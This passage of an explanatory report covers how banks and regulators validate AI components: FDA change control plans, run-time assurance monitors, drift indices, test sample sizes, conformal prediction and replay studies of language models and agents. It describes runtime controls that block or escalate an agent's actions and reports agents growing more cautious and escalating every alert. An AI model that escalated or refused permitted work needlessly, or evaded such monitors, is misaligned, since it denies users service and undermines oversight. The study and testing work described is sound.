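Makers of AI medical devices face a similar conflict between frequent updates and slow approval. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer can describe future changes in a *predetermined change control plan* as part of its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

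The FDA set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's current version (2025) keeps the same basic contents. A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. It also says whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether all devices will change in the same way.
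- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result, and release the update and tell users about it.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The 2024 text describes a hypothetical patient monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of no more than 2 percentage points. The manufacturer collects new data, retrains the model and tests it on cases not used in training. The update may go ahead if false alarms fall significantly and the statistical analysis shows detection has stayed above 88%.

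The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost 2 percentage points could lower detection from 90% to 80% while passing every test. If an update fails for a reason related to the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. If an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may repeat the test.

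Suppose that the retrained monitor also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this under the plan, however good the results, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The FDA gives other examples of changes that would need a new submission:

- A skin-lesion program moves from ordinary cameras to heat-sensing ones, or from doctors to patients.
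- A manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.
- A manufacturer wants to use a device on patients outside its intended population.

Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device will generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

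Other countries may follow. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of medical device regulators, describes the same three parts and calls for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, but it leaves each country to decide whether to accept such plans. Neither the FDA's hypothetical examples nor IMDRF's principles show how often updates made under a plan have harmed patients.

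The bank could write a similar plan for changes to its instruction template and for minor new versions of the language model. The head of cards would approve the test documents, pass marks and permitted types of change once, and a test service could then sign any new configuration that passed. The pass marks should include a separate minimum for invoices, because a new version could improve enough on payslips to hide a decline on invoices. The team that writes the instructions should not see the test documents, and the bank should regularly replace them with recent ones.

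The approach works less well when someone else controls the update. A device maker can withhold an update that fails its tests, but the bank can reject a new version only while the supplier still offers the old one. After that, it has to switch the model off or accept a version that failed.

The FDA now faces this problem too. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, was published in August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. It is not guidance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that these devices may change when the underlying model is updated. Manufacturers may therefore have to monitor that model as well as their own, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.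 The FDA paper also raises the idea that the agency could hold a file on an underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise any use of the model, and that each device maker would still have to show its own product was safe and effective.

### Limits that apply while the system runs

Approval and testing reduce errors but do not eliminate them. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, which lets a complex controller run a machine with a simpler one as backup. A small decision program monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can cause an accident. Engineers can check the decision program and the simple controller thoroughly, so they don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right.

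The simple controller has to take over while recovery is still possible. Engineers first work out the set R of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. At each step, the decision program allows the complex controller's command only if the machine will still be in R afterwards. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the machine starts in R, it stays in R, whatever the complex controller does.

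Suppose a drone is diving at 50 metres per second and its simple controller needs 200 metres of height to pull out. The decision program checks once a second. At 260 metres, another second of diving would leave 210 metres, so the learned controller may continue. At 210 metres, another second would leave only 160, so the simple controller takes over and pulls up.

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes it for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by conventional means. A system on American F-16 fighters applies the same idea to human pilots. If the plane is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the plane upright and pulls it into a climb.

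The method requires an available safe action and a precise description of the danger. The decision program also needs reliable measurements. A faulty altimeter would defeat it, much as the misread income defeated the bank's cap.

Some of an AI agent's actions meet these conditions. If the bank let its language model set card limits, a simple program could block any limit above $10,000 and leave the account unchanged until an officer had reviewed it. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the software in Tallam's design can pause the agent, pass the decision to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, alter the action, postpone it until a condition is met, or reverse it afterwards. It can also take earlier steps into account, for example by preventing an agent that has read a customer's bank statements from sending email outside the bank. These controls govern an agent's actions but do not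 check its reasoning, so a permitted action based on the wrong income would still go through.

Credit decisions fit the method poorly because refusing a loan can also do harm. A refusal protects the bank from a default, but it can leave the applicant without money for a car repair or push them towards a more expensive lender. The cap on the designer's limit protected the bank and still produced the wrong result. No simple bound on a single decision can protect both sides, because a limit can be too low as well as too high. Fairness is even harder to check this way, because unequal treatment may show up only across thousands of decisions. The patient monitor has a similar difficulty, because a missed alarm can lead to a death, but sounding the alarm whenever there is any doubt teaches nurses to ignore it.

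Sending uncertain cases to a person is often the best fallback, but the bank needs enough staff to review them. If 17% of 10,000 daily applications went to clerks and each took ten minutes, the work would take about 283 hours, or roughly 40 seven-hour shifts. If the language model failed completely, the bank would need about 238 shifts. Morrison Foerster report that banks may document and test their arrangements for suspending a system and continuing without it. For the card business, a realistic test would include measuring how long customers would wait.

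### Measuring drift with the population stability index

Approval rests on tests of past applicants, so the bank needs to know when current applicants start to look different. Lenders often use the *population stability index*, or PSI. The bank divides applications into bands and compares the share in each band now with the share expected from the data used for approval:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

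Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank applies the index to the scoring model's estimates of default risk.

| Risk band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel out a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher indicates a major shift. Under this rule the bank would do nothing, even though the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

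The thresholds are conventions, and the same PSI value can mean different things depending on the sample size. With ten bands and 100 recent applications, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. In a very large sample, 0.09 would almost certainly reflect a real change. The index can also stay low when a small group's share changes a lot. If freelancers rise from 2% to 4% of applicants, a PSI calculated with two bands, freelancers and everyone else, is only about 0.014.

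The bank's original test contained no invoices, so their expected share is zero and the PSI formula would require division by zero. Analysts usually substitute a small number, but the choice affects the result. If invoices now make up 20% of applications, substituting 1% gives a PSI of about 0.61, while substituting 0.01% gives about 1.56. Both are far above the usual threshold, but a rule that reports any document type missing from the test would be clearer.

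The bank should keep comparing new applications with the data used for approval. If it compared each month only with the previous one, a slow change could continue for years without raising an alarm. The index measures only how applications are distributed across the bands, so if an economic downturn made customers in every band more likely to default, the shares could stay the same while the model's estimates became badly wrong. Only outcomes analysis would reveal the problem. Individual errors can also leave the index unchanged. The designer's misread income would not have affected this PSI because it did not move the application into a different risk band.

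## What mathematics says about validating a learned component by testing

The PSI compares current applicants with those in the approval data, but it does not measure how much the original test proved. To measure that, a validator needs to work out which error rates a given number of test cases can rule out. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions.

### How many error-free cases a claim needs

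Suppose the language model misreads the income in a proportion p of applications. The bank tests it on n applications, which it picks independently and at random from those it receives. Each reading is correct with probability 1 − p, so all n are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The validator wants a model with an error rate of p or more to have at most a 5% chance of getting through without an error:

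(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.999) is −0.0010005. Dividing the first by the second gives 2,994.2, so the bank needs 2,995 applications without an error. For 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation. Safety engineers call this method statistical testing. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends it.

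If the bank wants to allow one error, it has to add the probability of exactly one error, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the probability of none and keep the total at or below 5%. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this raises the number of test cases required from 2,995 to 4,742.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the bank's target for income) | 149 | 236 | 313 |
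| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The bank should choose a column before the test starts. If it plans for 2,995 cases, finds one error and continues to 4,742, it gives a bad model a second chance to pass. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time.

The bank's earlier test found 10 errors in 1,000 applications. By the same method, that result supports an error rate below about 1.7%, so the model met its 2% target on payslips.

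In classical statistics, "95% confidence" describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars. It does not mean that the tested system has a 95% probability of being good. That probability also depends on how plausible a low error rate was before the test.

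### Very low error rates

The required number of cases grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, so the most demanding claims are impossible to test. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. Aircraft designers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, this observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

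Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers corrected it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

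A developer's good track record helps less than people may expect. If the last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. The formula applies only if the products are similar enough to count as repeated trials, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

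Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the expected wait for a single failure is about ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception for software that rarely receives inputs in real use, because testers can get through years of its operation quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 1.32 years for one with a single input a day. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, but the example bank comes close. It can run thousands of documents overnight and does not need a one-in-a-billion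 error rate.

The bank's bottleneck is determining the right answers. If two clerks each spend ten minutes on an application, 2,995 applications take about 1,000 hours, and 29,956 take about 10,000. A 2% target therefore takes little work to check, 1 in 1,000 is practical for an important model, and 1 in 10,000 is a large project.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

A validator often has other reasons to trust or distrust a model, such as its record elsewhere or the safeguards around it. Bayesian statistics can combine these with test results. Before the test, the validator expresses their beliefs as probabilities, known as a *prior*, and then updates them with the results. A prior chosen for convenience may contain beliefs that nobody can defend. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by using only the beliefs that the validator can justify and taking the least favourable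 prior that fits them.

Suppose that, before testing, the validator can justify 90% confidence that the language model's error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in the model's favour start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1. Each correct reading multiplies them by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009, so 830 consecutive correct readings are enough. If the validator starts with only 10% confidence, the test needs 5,710.

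Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread for self-driving cars. The classical method requires about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes deaths no more often than human drivers do. The requirement is 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident of this.

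The savings are real only if the initial confidence is justified. For a self-driving car, that confidence might come from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional means. A bank that knows little about how its supplier trained a language model would struggle to justify 90% confidence in an error rate of 1 in 10,000, so it should plan for at least the classical number of tests.

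Cautious assumptions can also greatly increase the testing needed after a single failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much testing would justify 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, the program needs 4,602 tasks without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. With one of their cautious priors, the corresponding numbers are 46,861 and 52,320. For some sets of prior beliefs, no amount of later success makes up for one failure.

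### When the test differs from use

All these numbers hold only if the test cases come from the same population as the cases in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. For the example bank, even 29,956 error-free payslips would be no evidence of how reliably the component handles invoices.

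The bank can still limit the damage from a known gap in its testing. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a conservative estimate in which the system always fails when an assumption does not hold. Suppose photographed documents make up 5% of applications, the test left them out, and the error rate on everything else is at most 0.1%. The overall error rate could then be as high as 5.1%, almost all of it from the untested 5%. Testing more payslips would hardly lower this figure, but sending photographed documents to clerks would remove them from the calculation.

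Test cases also need to be independent. Payslips from the same payroll software look alike, so the model may read all of them correctly or all of them wrongly. If 2,995 payslips come in only 60 equally common layouts and the layout alone determines the result, the bank has in effect tested 60 cases. Sixty successes rule out an error rate above 4.9%, compared with 0.1% for 2,995 independent successes.

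Real samples usually fall between these extremes. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence greatly changed what an assessor could claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to check how far doubts about independence weaken a claim. Its example is a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors used for the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station.

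### Outcomes that come late or never

A clerk can check the language model's work immediately by reading the payslip. A validator must wait a year to check the scoring model's predictions, so a test in December 2026 can only cover people who applied in 2025 or earlier. If the economy or the mix of applicants has changed since then, a test that is accurate for those people can still mislead the validator about current applicants.

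Comparing estimated risks with actual defaults also takes many customers. If a model accurately estimates a 3% risk for each of 1,000 customers, about 30 should default, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 20 and 40. If the true risk were 4%, about 40 would default, so about half of such tests would still fall within that range and raise no alarm. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so 1,000 customers give less information than 1,000 independent cases.

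Refused applicants are a harder problem because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 7,000 receive cards and 210 of those default, a rate of 3%. If the bank had accepted everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 2.1%, if every refused applicant had repaid, to 32.1%, if none had. If a model wrongly treats freelancers as risky, the bank will refuse them and never collect the repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

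Analysts often estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by assuming they would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar characteristics, a technique called *reject inference*. The lender's repayment data cannot confirm this assumption because they cover only accepted applicants. Credit bureau records add outcomes only for refused applicants whom another lender accepted.

The most direct remedy is a small experiment. If the bank gave cards with a $500 limit to a random 150 of the 3,000 people it would otherwise refuse, it would risk at most $75,000 and learn roughly how many default. It would also be lending to people its model rates as likely to get into difficulty, so approval for the trial should cover how to protect them as well as the bank's losses.

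Self-driving cars raise a similar difficulty. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can override the driving software. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the simulation. Likewise, the freelance designer's repayment on a $4,800 limit does not show what would have happened at $8,000.

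Even when the outcome is known, a vague record of it can mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad's monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. In one of their scenarios, an assessor who knows which type of failure occurred loses all confidence in the monitor after a single failure, while one who knows only that the monitor failed can return to 95% confidence after enough further successes. The second assessor is more confident only because the log left out the type of failure. The bank's records should therefore show whether each misread income was too high or too low, because the two errors harm different people.

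### New versions

A test result applies only to the version tested. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show that an assessor who uses the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for its replacement can predict too few failures after testing the new system, even when the new system is certain to be more reliable than the old one.

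Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra driving a new version needs when the old one has completed the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no extra miles. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but has only a moderately reliable comparison for the new one.

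For document reading, the bank can restart the count with little effort by running the new version on documents that clerks have already labelled. It should not reuse the same documents too often. Suppose a team tries ten versions on the same 2,995 applications, and each version has a true error rate of 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one version makes no errors. The team would naturally choose that version, so it needs fresh documents for the final test.

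### Models that tie on the test

Two models can get the same test result for different reasons. Suppose one model finds a person's income by looking for the words "net pay", while another takes the last figure on the page. On the bank's payslips, both methods might be right 99% of the time. On an invoice, the last figure may be a total that includes tax, and the words "net pay" may not appear. The training data and the test do not determine which of several models the developers end up with, a problem machine-learning researchers call *underspecification*.

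Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google demonstrated the effect in 2020. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random choices during training. The models performed about equally well on ordinary test data but differed on harder tests, such as reading eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. A larger test of the usual kind would not have distinguished them, because it would have contained more of the cases on which they agreed.

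The example bank could look for the problem in its scoring model by training it ten times with different random choices and comparing the results. If one applicant's estimated risk ranges from 2% to 9% across the ten models, the data do not determine the estimate, and the bank could send that application to an officer. This check needs no repayment outcomes, so it works for refused applicants too. It can miss errors that all ten models share. The bank cannot retrain its supplier's language model in this way, so for that model it has to rely on tests that deliberately include unusual documents.

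### A guarantee that needs little knowledge of the model

Error rates describe a model's overall performance, but an officer also needs to know how far to trust an individual estimate. *Conformal prediction* turns an estimate into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It needs no assumptions about the model (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*), so the bank can use it on a model it cannot inspect.

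The basic method has four steps, set out in general form by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Applied to income, they are:

1. Choose a measure of error, such as the difference in dollars between the extracted income and the true one.
2. Calculate it for n applications that played no part in building the system and whose true income clerks have established.
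3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 80%, take the one in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that amount to each new extracted income, and subtract it, to get the range.

Suppose nine applications have errors of $0, $10, $20, $30, $50, $70, $100, $150 and $900. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth-smallest error is $150. If the model extracts an income of $4,200 from the next application, the range is $4,050 to $4,350.

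The guarantee holds because, if the new application is just like the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and so of being no more than $150. A poor model would still satisfy the guarantee, but its ranges would be too wide to be useful. For 90% coverage, the bank would have to use the ninth error and allow $900 either way, and for 95% it would need at least 19 applications.

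The bank could use the range to decide which cases need a person. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a similar decision, when a model should decline to answer. With an income of $4,050 to $4,350, the cap is at least $8,100, so the designer's request for $8,000 passes at either end. With the misread $2,400, the range is $2,250 to $2,550 and the cap falls between $4,500 and $5,100. Because the limit now depends on where in the range the income lies, the bank would send the case to a clerk, who could open the invoices. The true income of $4,200 is well outside the range. The clerk would see the case because the cap was uncertain, not because the method had recognised the misreading.

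The 80% is an average over all applications. If 80% of applicants are salaried and 20% freelance, the bank could cover every salaried applicant and no freelancers and still meet the 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that a basic version of conformal prediction for classification tends to cover difficult groups too rarely, and *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) seeks to address this problem. The bank could calibrate invoices separately if it had enough of them. The average also may not hold for the cases that the bank lets through without a clerk, so the bank should measure the error rate for those cases directly.

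The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable, so if someone shuffled the applications, nobody could tell from their contents which had arrived last. Drift breaks this condition. If the nine calibration applications contained payslips and the tenth contains invoices, the tenth error is more likely to be the largest of the ten than to hold any other rank. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe versions that give some calibration cases more weight to correct for certain kinds of change, but the bank would have to know or estimate how its applicants had changed.

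Late outcomes are a problem here too, because step 2 needs true values. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) proves a guarantee for calibration cases whose true values are unknown, using estimated errors instead. A lender would then need good reason to trust the estimates.

### What a proof can cover

Testing checks a sample of inputs, while *formal verification* proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Suppose a tiny neural network estimates default risk from monthly income alone. It calculates h = max(0, 5 − income ÷ 1,000) and estimates the risk as 2% plus h percentage points. For any income from $4,000 to $4,400, h is between 0.6 and 1, so the estimated risk is between 2.6% and 3%. The estimate also never rises as income rises. Both results follow from the formula, so they hold even for incomes that nobody has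 tested.

Tools can prove similar properties of much larger networks. Researchers have compared these tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, which held its sixth round in 2025. A commonly tested property is that small changes to an input do not change the model's answer. As networks grow, the number of cases to check separately can increase exponentially, and faster methods may give bounds too loose to show whether the property holds.

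No proof about the network can establish that 3% of real applicants with that estimate will default. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its environment, and the description may not match reality. They also noted that proofs and proof software can contain errors. They expected better techniques to reduce these errors greatly, but the mismatch with reality would remain.

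The main obstacle to proving the language model correct is stating what to prove. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "the applicant's true monthly income" that covers every possible invoice. The bank could prove that its rule table never exceeds the cap, but the designer's $4,800 limit would meet that condition.

### What a validator can sign

A validator who signs "the model is accurate" is making a claim that no test can support. The evidence from a well-run test of the example bank's language model would support something closer to this:

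> From January to June, language model 2.3, with instruction template 12 and settings file 31, read monthly income to within 5% in at least 98% of card applications supported by payslips. This statement has 95% confidence, based on 10 errors in a random sample of 1,000. It does not cover invoices or photographs, and it expires on 31 December, or earlier if the model, template or settings change.

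The result covers payslip applications from January to June because the sample came from them. Relying on it in July means judging that applications have stayed similar. The version covers the model, its instructions and its settings. Salako and Muhammad define their driving data just as narrowly, with an example limited to urban roads, daytime, dry weather, junctions with traffic lights, a range of speeds and one software version.

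For the scoring model, the validator would have to name an earlier period and a smaller population: people who received cards at least a year ago, at the limits they were given. If the bank has not run a trial with refused applicants, the validator should specify that the statement does not cover them.

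## Laboratory tests of replay, explanations and stated reasons

A validator can state how often the language model misreads incomes, but the freelance designer wants to know why the model produced one reading of $2,400. To find out, the example bank could run the model again on the same invoices or read the reasons the model gave in its memo. For the scoring model, the bank could calculate which inputs raised the estimated risk. Researchers have tested each approach in the laboratory, where they can repeat a case many times and know exactly what they changed.

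### How often a replay gives the same output

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so identical inputs should give identical text.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested at IBM whether five models gave identical outputs when they repeated three financial tasks. The models answered questions about banks' annual reports, turned questions into database queries and wrote client summaries in a fixed format. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

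| Model | Annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3, 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. With only 16 runs per cell, the 95% interval around a rate of 12.5% is 3.5% to 36.0%. A perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 80.6%.

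Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that larger models are inherently less repeatable and that the largest fails "regardless of configuration". The first claim is based on a single model of that size, and the second fits poorly with their own figures, in which GPT-OSS repeated 31.3% of its database queries at the higher temperature. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a set of instructions, then measured how far repeated lists overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The same GPT-OSS model scored lowest, at 0.39, while the 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.77 on the same instructions. But a Mistral model with 675 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion. Khatchadourian and Franco's result therefore seems to hold for GPT-OSS but not for large models in general.

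### Why identical requests diverge

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to the way computers add. Computers round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

A server handles requests from many customers together in a batch, and for speed it splits up the additions differently depending on the batch size. The token scores for the bank's request therefore differ slightly when the service is busy. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, their order can flip, and the model then continues from the new token.

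Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". That difference is harmless in a biography, but when a model reads a smudged invoice, the tokens it rates as almost equally likely could be the digits of an income.

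The remedy is to keep the order of the additions the same whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdown can be greater even when few requests need repeatable output. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that one such request in a batch of eleven cut the whole server's speed from 931 tokens a second to 415. They propose generating text at full speed, rechecking it in groups of a fixed size and redoing it from the first mismatch. Only requests that need repeatable output are rechecked, so a bank could use the method for card applications and skip it for staff emails.

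Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a repeatable mode. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both modes by varying the batch, how the server splits a long input, and its reuse of earlier computation. vLLM's mode passed every test with a Llama model, but both modes produced some mismatches in every kind of test with a smaller Gemma model. An engine that Qin and colleagues built with a computer-checked proof of repeatability matched in all 5,488 comparisons. The researchers compared raw scores, so a mismatch would not always change the text. They also point out that a repeatable system can still be wrong. For example, it could read the designer's income as $2,400 every time.

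The bank can use these methods only if it runs the model itself. With a hosted model it depends on the supplier, and suppliers are withdrawing even the temperature setting. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the services for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected requests that included a temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

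A log can therefore contain a setting that never took effect. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, found that the logs from his own experiment recorded a temperature of zero for requests to Anthropic that had not included a temperature. The bank should record what it sent and what the supplier accepted, not what its settings file contains.

### Replaying decisions on newer models

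For most purposes the bank cares more about the decision than the wording, and decisions repeat much more consistently. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) ran 32 financial cases through Claude Opus 5, for 960 runs in total. In one run, the model referred a credit application that it usually approved, citing a single late payment, a reason a reviewer might well have accepted. Han treats this as proof that decisions can change, not as an estimate of how often they do.

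Changing the model version mattered more. Han compared four releases of Claude Opus spread over 185 days. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first in all 32 cases, but agreement later fell to 29 of 32. Every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases changed different cases, so an auditor could not use a stable total to identify which old decisions to recheck.

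Agents can reach the same decision by different paths. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 100 synthetic compliance and data-quality cases, three times each. On average, 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's reached the most common decision for their case, but only 52% and 45% followed the most common path, defined as every tool call with its inputs and results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 escalated a data problem all three times. Its search for similar problems found nothing in one run, while a different search term in the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. An examiner who replayed the case and compared only the decisions would miss that difference.

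The number of replays affects the result too. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. A bank that compares suppliers should replay each supplier's agent the same number of times.

High agreement can also be a bad sign. When Han passed cases along a chain of 40 agents built on a small model, the verdicts became more repeatable than with five agents, partly because the chain escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, some of which a single agent had cleared. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted every tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly because they had all lost the same information. Comparing them with a separate log of completed calls exposed all 48 deletions.

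### Whether a firm needs identical text

Khatchadourian and Franco classify GPT-OSS as "non-compliant" because its outputs vary. They write that "Regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs", but cite no rule for this. The guidance they quote elsewhere calls for consistent, traceable decisions and proper documentation, which a firm could provide even if the wording of the outputs varied. Regulation B's record-keeping rule requires a lender to retain information but does not require the lender to be able to regenerate it.

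Supervisors may still expect firms to be able to repeat a result. The Monetary Authority of Singapore lists reproducibility and auditability among good practices for AI, according to *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. A firm could reasonably take reproducibility to mean reaching the same decision, or the same figure within a tolerance. Requiring identical output, character for character, would be much stricter and would rule out many capable models without making any decision more accurate.

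Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, had a language model extract the injured body part and the cause of injury from 3,000 synthetic insurance claims, as inputs to a model of claim costs. They saved the raw answers, so anyone can repeat the later calculations without calling the language model again. The card bank could likewise save the extracted income and recalculate the cap from it.

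A stored output is also likely to outlast the ability to replay the model. Four of the eight services in Sarkar's study disappeared within ten weeks of the measurements. The designer complained after some months, and by then the bank might have had no model to replay.

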